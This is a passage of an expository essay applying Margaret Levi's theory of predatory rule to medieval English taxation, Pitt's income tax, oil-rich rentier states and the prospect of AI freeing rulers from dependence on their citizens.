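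Levi's defenders could cite Magna Carta, the charter of rights that King John granted his barons in 1215 after a disastrous defeat in France. Boucoyannis answers that the barons rebelled because John had been making heavy demands on them for almost two decades. Only two of the charter's 63 articles dealt with taxation, and later versions left both out. By 1400 Parliament had asked kings to reconfirm the charter forty times, usually when the kings wanted money, and it kept paying for their promises even though they repeatedly broke them.

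Taxes were not Parliament's main business at first, and only 15% of meetings in the two decades before the "Model Parliament" of 1295 concerned them. Boucoyannis thinks Parliament met regularly because it was also a high court, and people always needed justice, whereas kings needed war taxes only occasionally.

Harriss, in *War and the emergence of the English parliament, 1297-1360*, gives war a larger part, but his evidence also points to a strong Crown. Lawyers of the time held that subjects had to pay if the safety of the realm required it, and the English paid direct taxes in 17 of the 23 years between 1337 and 1360. The Commons, the representatives of the towns and counties, rarely disputed that they had to pay, and argued about conditions instead. In 1346 and 1348, for instance, they said the final year of a tax should not be collected if there was a truce or peace by then. Edward III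 collected it both times, because each truce had briefly lapsed. In France it was the monarchs who made concessions to taxpayers. They had to haggle with local assemblies, stop collecting when a truce began, and sometimes give money back.

Boucoyannis accepts that bargaining may have been important later, once Parliament existed and could bind the whole country. From then on, her account is compatible with Levi's. Kings gave Parliament more say and got more revenue than they could have by negotiating with each county. The two accounts conflict over how Parliament began. In Levi's, a weak king conceded it, while in Boucoyannis's, a strong king ordered people to attend.

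If Boucoyannis is right, the evidence supports Levi's general theory better than it supports her history. On this evidence, English kings had more bargaining power than French ones, and they taxed more heavily and conceded less, as the theory predicts. The paradox also disappears, since a strong Crown would be expected to tax well. The evidence gives less support to the idea of quasi-voluntary compliance. Boucoyannis doubts the term suits medieval England, where early taxes mostly paid for the king's private wars over his family's lands and gave taxpayers little in return.

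### Britain's income tax

Britain went to war with revolutionary France in 1793, but its prime minister, William Pitt, did not introduce an income tax until 1799. Cousins (2018), in *The Failure of the First Income Tax*, explains the delay. An income tax requires people to tell officials what they earn, and Adam Smith had warned that no people would put up with such an inquiry. Pitt therefore began by raising existing taxes, including those on servants and carriages, but they brought in far too little. The national debt, £78 million in 1750, had reached £391 million by 1798. The old taxes also barely touched the profits of trade, which by Pitt's estimate made up 44% of national income.

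War created the need for an income tax and made it possible to introduce one by changing what taxpayers needed from the government. Merchants depended on the navy to protect their ships, and a French invasion would have ruined their credit. The City of London's council called the powers in Pitt's bill "repugnant to the feelings of Englishmen", yet approved the principle of a wartime income tax.

The tax began at under 1% on incomes above £60 a year and rose to 10% on those above £200. Pitt expected £10 million in the first year. He got less than £6 million, according to Conversable Economist's *When Britain Repealed Its Income Tax in 1816* (2018). Much of the shortfall came from concessions he had made to get the tax accepted. Taxpayers declared their own incomes, and the local commissioners who checked the declarations could not demand to see anyone's accounts. Traders had the further privilege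 of declaring to special commercial commissioners, who filed each return under a number instead of a name. In London, large trading and financial companies chose 13 of the 18 commissioners.

Cousins calculates that the government collected only 27% of the revenue it had predicted from commercial income, against 81% from everything else. The first figure is approximate because it counts only what traders paid through the commercial commissioners, who existed in 20 of 57 counties, and some traders must have paid through the ordinary ones. But those 20 counties included most of the main centres of trade, so payments elsewhere are unlikely to make up the difference.

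Pitt's successor, Henry Addington, repealed the tax during a short peace in 1802 and brought it back in 1803 with a different method of collection. Avery Jones points out that the new tax yielded as much at 5% as Pitt's had at 10%, mainly because of deduction at source. Suppose a landowner has an income of £100 and owes a lender £20 of it in interest. He pays £5 in tax on the full £100, but gives the lender only £19 and keeps the other £1. In effect, the landowner has paid £4 on the £80 that is his, and the lender has paid £1 on his £20. The lender declares nothing, so he has no chance to lie. The landowner has a good reason to make the deduction, because otherwise he pays the lender's tax himself.

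Two constraints thus changed at different times. Between 1793 and 1799 the war shifted bargaining power towards the government, enough for Pitt to get the tax but not to inspect a merchant's books. In 1803 the cost of measuring and checking incomes fell. The end of the war was close to an experiment, because it reversed the first change and left the second in place. The government wanted to keep the tax to reduce a debt of over £700 million. UK Parliament's *Income tax abolished and reintroduced* records almost 400 petitions against it, and on 18 March 1816 the House of Commons voted it down, by 37 votes according to Law & Liberty's *Reforming a Fiscal Revolution*. Taxpayers stopped the cheapest method Britain had ever had of taxing incomes as soon as they no longer needed protection from Napoleon. This supports Levi's view that the politics of getting people to accept a tax matters more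 than the economic cost of collecting it.

### Why would a ruler accept limits?

In a 1990 review of Levi's book, the political scientist Barry Weingast praised the theory but noted that, while it explains what a predatory ruler does under given constraints, it does not directly address how a predatory state becomes one with explicit limits on its power, or why representative institutions arise.

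Weingast looked for the answer in competition between states. A large war puts a ruler under fiscal stress, and even a predatory ruler may then trade some of his power for money. The trade works only if he can make a credible commitment, a promise that others believe because breaking it would hurt him. A king who can cancel his debts whenever he likes finds it hard to borrow. Lenders have more reason to trust him if a parliament controls his taxes and can withhold the revenue.

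Invented numbers show how much this can be worth. Suppose that lenders want to earn 5% a year on average, and that they see a 10% chance each year that the king will default and repay nothing. They will charge him an interest rate *r* at which

0.9 × (1 + *r*) = 1.05

so *r* is about 16.7%. If he can spend £1 million a year on interest, he can carry a debt of £6 million. If a parliament makes default unthinkable, he pays 5% and can carry £20 million. By giving up the power to cheat his lenders, he gains £14 million to spend on the war.

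States that accept such limits may therefore win wars against states that do not. Weingast gave the Dutch revolt against Spain and England's defeat of France as examples. Boucoyannis cites research on eleven European countries between the seventeenth century and the First World War, where governments limited by a parliament raised more revenue than the others. But she objects to tracing representation to the bargains of the seventeenth century, since England's Parliament was already four hundred years old by then. Weingast's argument thus explains how Parliament gained control over the Crown better than it explains why England had a parliament.

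Most of this amends Levi's theory without replacing it. Weingast's ruler still wants revenue and bargains for it, and war puts pressure on constraints that Levi had already named. But Weingast does replace the assumption that a ruler will always loosen the constraints on him if he can, since a king who needs to borrow may do better to tighten one.

His argument also changes what the theory implies about desperate rulers. Brutus and Cassius needed money at once to survive, and they took ten years of taxes from the people of Asia, who could not refuse. Kings in the same position had to give up powers in return for loans and taxes when their lenders could refuse. A high discount rate can therefore lead to plunder or to constitutional government, depending on whether the people with the money can withhold it.

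## What follows for a ruler who no longer needs citizens to cooperate?

Citizens can bargain by withholding money only if the ruler needs it. A ruler whose revenue comes from oil, or from machines that do most of a country's work, needs much less from them. The implications of Levi's theory for such a ruler can be derived from her three constraints, but her book does not state them. She came close in 2007, when she described taxation in her notes for *Political Violence, Policy Disasters, and Distrust of Government* as a "basis for vesting in government and demanding real representation".

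When a ruler has income from elsewhere, citizens lose their bargaining power over revenue. Their refusal to pay taxes would cost him little, so he has no reason to offer them services or a parliament in return. *Collective Action in the Evolution of Pre-Modern States*, which draws on Levi among others, predicts that rulers will provide few public goods, use more coercion and be unaccountable to taxpayers who have little bargaining power. Citizens may still have power as soldiers, officials and voters, or through rioting.

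Cheaper monitoring makes consent less valuable even to a ruler who taxes his people. In the example of the 100 taxpayers, winning over the 60 conditional payers was worth 60*k*, where *k* is the cost of forcing one person to pay. If *k* falls from 0.5 to 0.1, that value drops from 30 to 6, and the ruler's net revenue from force alone rises from 55 to 91. A ruler who does not tax citizens has no enforcement costs to save, so their willingness to pay is worth nothing to him.

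AI may well lower *k*. Agrawal and Fox (2026) argue in *The Smarter State?* that it loosens long-standing limits on what state and local governments can know and administer, including in taxation and enforcement. They expect larger jurisdictions to benefit most because they have more data. But better detection also helps a ruler who governs by consent, because honest taxpayers can see that the state catches cheats. With *k* at 0.1, a ruler should still earn people's trust if doing so costs 5, but not if it costs 10.

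The discount rate changes the most. A secure ruler in Levi's theory spares his people because his later revenue depends on them. In the earlier calculation, squeezing merchants and farmers brought in an extra 50 this year and cost 40 in every later year, so a ruler did it only if his yearly risk of overthrow passed 44%. Suppose machines now supply most of his revenue, and ruining the same people costs him only 4 a year. He gains by squeezing them if

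50 > 4*d*/(1 − *d*)

which is true when *d* is below about 0.93, or when his yearly risk of overthrow is above about 7%. If his later revenue does not depend on them at all, he gains however patient and secure he is.

Levi's theory implies only that a ruler who no longer needs citizens to cooperate loses his financial reason to treat them well. He might still do so out of kindness, or because they could overthrow him.

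### Evidence from states with outside income

The nearest modern cases are rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue. Most cross-country studies have found that dictatorships with more oil are less likely to become democracies. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that countries with and without oil differ in many other ways, and that a country may depend on oil because bad government has ruined its other industries. Using data from 1800 to 2006, they examined whether countries became less democratic as their own resource income rose, and found no such tendency. Of 53 states that relied on resources, they classed 45 as better off politically or unaffected, and only eight as possible victims of a "resource curse".

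Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, used the same data and models but allowed the effect of oil to change around 1980. They agree that there was no strong effect before the 1970s. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries producing at least $100 of oil per person a year did so at less than half the rate of other countries, and those producing at least $500 did so at a fifth of the rate. Andersen and Ross also point out that Haber and Menaldo's 53 states had no comparison group. Those states became slightly more democratic, but states without oil moved much further toward democracy.

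Their explanation of the timing supports Levi's theory, because it depends on who received the oil money rather than how much oil a country had. Until the late 1960s, a few Western companies known as the Seven Sisters took most of the profit from oil produced outside the West. They controlled shipping and marketing, and their contracts heavily favoured them. Then governments took over the companies' assets, mostly between 1973 and 1976, and prices soared. Rulers now had a large income that they did not need to ask their citizens for.

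The change also came just before dictatorships fell across Latin America and Eastern Europe, where few governments depended on oil revenue. In one comparison, Andersen and Ross follow eleven countries that were already significant producers in 1960. Six are on the Persian Gulf, and two others, the United States and Canada, were already democracies with little room to become more democratic. Andersen and Ross's statistical models control for lasting differences between countries, but would not control for a change specific to Gulf politics around 1980. Even so, in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross (2013) judges that there is robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes more durable.

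The evidence does not settle why. Oil lets a ruler lower taxes, which removes an occasion for bargaining, and it also lets him buy supporters. Levi's theory covers both, but the difference matters to ordinary people, who still receive something if the ruler has to buy their support.

Norway was a democracy long before it discovered its first major oil field in 1969, and it has remained one. But Norwegians still pay substantial taxes on their income and spending, and the state saves much of its oil money in a fund. Norway therefore doesn't show what happens to a democracy that finds oil and stops taxing its people.

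A much older set of cases gives similar results. In *The distribution of power and inclusiveness across deep time*, Feinman, Stasavage and colleagues (2026) compared 40 cases from 31 premodern states. They used texts and ruins to score each case for autocracy, recording, for instance, whether the ruler's palace was more than five times the size of an average house. Differences in income from sources that rulers could monopolize, such as mines, trade routes and slave estates, accounted for about 54% of the variation in autocracy, compared with 11% for differences in population. The study continues a line of research that began with Levi's book.

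The causation could run the other way, because an autocrat is better placed to seize a mine or a trade route. The measures also overlap somewhat, since a royal estate is both a source of income and a sign of a powerful king. In the opinion piece *Democracy Depends on Broad-Based Taxation*, Feinman makes the stronger claim that representation withers once governments stop relying on their people's money, even if formal institutions survive. A correlation across ancient states is weak evidence for that claim, and Norway's experience has not been a test of it.

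### Why a ruler might hold his country back

A ruler with outside income may obstruct development as well as neglect it, for the reason given in Robinson's model: public investment also strengthens his rivals. Suppose one more unit of spending on infrastructure such as roads raises the country's output by *m*, of which the ruling group keeps a share *s*, and raises the group's chance of losing power by *q*. The group stops spending at the point where

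*s* × *m* = 1 + *d* × *q* × *V*

*V* is how much better off the group expects to be in power than out of it. The left side is the group's gain from the last unit of spending. The right side is its expected loss, from both the unit spent and the added danger of overthrow. An oil field raises *V*, because whoever rules gets most of the oil money, but it does not make roads more productive. The group therefore builds fewer roads.

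A more patient ruler (a higher *d*) also spends less in this equation. That result depends partly on Robinson's assumption that infrastructure lasts only one period. When he lets it last longer, patience also gives the ruler a reason to build, and the model no longer determines which effect is larger.

Robinson points to Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which had 90,000 miles of road at independence. Only 6,000 miles were left under Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled from 1965 to 1997 and feared that roads would help citizens organize against him. Haiti's roads shrank from 500 miles in 1959 to 370 in 1969 under the Duvalier family. Robinson argues that the Duvaliers, and the Somozas in Nicaragua, felt secure for many years and still took what they could. He admits that a long reign does not prove that the ruler expected one, but he thinks the historical record shows that these rulers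 did.

South Korea's dictators were in much more danger, from communists at home and across the border, yet they redistributed land and developed the economy. This counts against the idea that insecure rulers plunder. It fits the rest of the derivation better, because South Korea had few natural resources and an educated population, so its rulers had little revenue to draw on except from what their people produced.

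### The argument about AI

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI could free states from their people far more completely than oil has. In their account, governments serve citizens partly because of elections but also because they cannot function without them. They describe three kinds of dependence:

- **Taxes.** Governments need productive citizens to tax. If AI does most of the work, they can tax its profits instead.
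- **Security forces.** Police and soldiers can refuse orders, or stand aside while others overthrow the government. Automated surveillance and weapons cannot object in this way if they remain under the government's control, and a ruler who has them no longer needs the contingent consent of volunteers.
- **The legal system.** People write, interpret and enforce laws, and use their own judgement in doing so. If AI takes over much of this work, the law may become too complex for citizens to use against the state.

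Kulveit and colleagues cite Levi's book for the point that even basic functions of democratic states rely more on voluntary compliance than on constant coercion. They add their own argument about what happens when states no longer need that cooperation. They also compare an AI-powered state to a rentier state, but cite other scholars for that comparison.

Automated security forces would be the largest break with the past, because oil money has never removed the need for soldiers. Mobutu kept his army weak so that it could not threaten him. In one version of Robinson's model, a ruling group that is hard to dislodge builds more infrastructure but also takes more of everyone else's wealth. Robinson notes that, in practice, such seizures have usually ruined the economy, as Idi Amin's did in Uganda, because the victims had skills the country needed. If machines had those skills, the ruler would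 lose much less by taking people's property.

AI officials would also have no private wealth for a ruler to confiscate. Fear of such confiscation shaped tax collection under the Qing emperors. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI systems, if the state can control them, do not take bribes or build rival centres of power. A ruler served by such systems could have accurate tax records without frightening tax collectors.

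Kulveit and colleagues describe milder outcomes in which life might look good, with less crime and better public services, while citizens lose their influence over the state. They also describe governments in which politicians formally decide but AI systems advise them, draft the laws and carry them out. Levi's theory does not fit that case well, because it assumes that a person or group actually decides revenue policy.

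In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) make the rentier comparison while proposing a tax on tokens, the small units of text by which AI companies bill their customers. They cite Kulveit and colleagues but not Levi. They claim that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is not true of Saudi Arabia or Oman, whose governments have spent oil money on public jobs and services. These two countries are better evidence that a ruler can keep his people fairly comfortable without giving them much say. Irwin and colleagues also call Norway a rentier state, which is misleading because the country still taxes its citizens broadly.

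The proposal by Irwin and colleagues would make a tax on AI cheaper to collect. Cloud companies already keep records of the computing that AI firms use, so a government could check a few large companies instead of millions of people. Reliable checks do not exist yet, because only the AI company can see everything its model generates, and businesses that run models on their own machines could avoid the tax. Irwin and colleagues want governments to act before those governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. But Levi's theory implies that a successful tax would carry a risk they do not discuss, because it would give rulers a large, easily collected income that does not depend on anyone's work.

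### Who would control the income from AI?

Governments still depend heavily on workers. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) report in *The future of tax policy* that about three quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labour. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that it is still uncertain whether AI will cause mass unemployment.

Moderate automation would not necessarily enrich the state as oil does. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, model the European Union, whose members generally tax labour more heavily than capital. In their main scenario, the share of tasks done by capital rises by 5 percentage points in the private sector and 2.5 in public services. Output grows by 12%, but tax receipts grow by less because more of the income goes to lightly taxed capital. The deficit rises by nearly 1% of the economy's total value added if public services keep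 pace with demand, but falls by 1.5% if governments hold services at today's level.

A government with a growing deficit still needs its taxpayers. But Bastani and colleagues keep tax rates fixed and assume that everyone who loses a task finds other work. A ruler maximizing revenue would raise taxes on capital as far as its owners let him.

With much more automation, taxes on labour could no longer support a state, because if wages are only 5% of output, even a 100% tax on them cannot raise more than that. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood therefore expect governments to rely on taxing consumption for as long as people do most of the consuming. People would still pay taxes, but this would not necessarily give them bargaining power. Someone who lives on government payments and pays tax when he spends them is only returning some of the ruler's own money, so he cannot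 threaten to withhold anything that the ruler did not give him.

The owners of AI companies could make such a threat. Rulers gained little from oil while the Seven Sisters kept the profits, and AI companies can also keep profits from governments. Irwin and colleagues note that multinational technology firms already avoid tax by moving ownership of their digital assets to subsidiaries in low-tax countries. Korinek and Lockwood add that highly autonomous AI companies might reinvest most of their surplus and so report little taxable profit. Many governments would also be trying to tax foreign owners. In Bastani and colleagues' model, foreign ownership of capital worsens public finances because income paid abroad escapes the consumption tax and may escape the capital tax.

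A ruler could nationalize AI companies, as oil states nationalized wells. But AI companies are easier to move than oil fields, because engineers can emigrate and the companies can run copies of their models abroad. Most governments also have no leading AI company to seize. If rulers have to bargain with the owners, Levi's theory predicts that the owners will receive the concessions that taxpayers once did, such as exemptions and a say in policy. These concessions would limit the ruler without helping anyone but the owners. A ruler strong enough to tax the owners heavily, as medieval English kings taxed their nobles, could avoid making concessions to either owners or citizens.

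Democratic institutions might still protect people after rulers stop depending on citizens' cooperation, even though that dependence helped to sustain the institutions. An elected ruler needs votes, and citizens control their votes whether or not they have jobs. Robinson thinks predatory states, as he defines them, arise only in non-democracies. Most of the evidence on oil concerns dictatorships that failed to become democracies, and there is much less evidence on whether democracies collapse when they find oil.

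But votes limit a ruler only if he has to accept the result. If he ignores an election, taxpayers can stop paying and soldiers can refuse to protect him. English kings reconfirmed Magna Carta mostly when they wanted money, which suggests that a ruler may need a continuing reason to respect even an established limit on his power. Norway's government still needs its citizens as taxpayers, police and soldiers, so its experience with oil cannot show whether elections would survive if the government did not need citizens in any of these roles.
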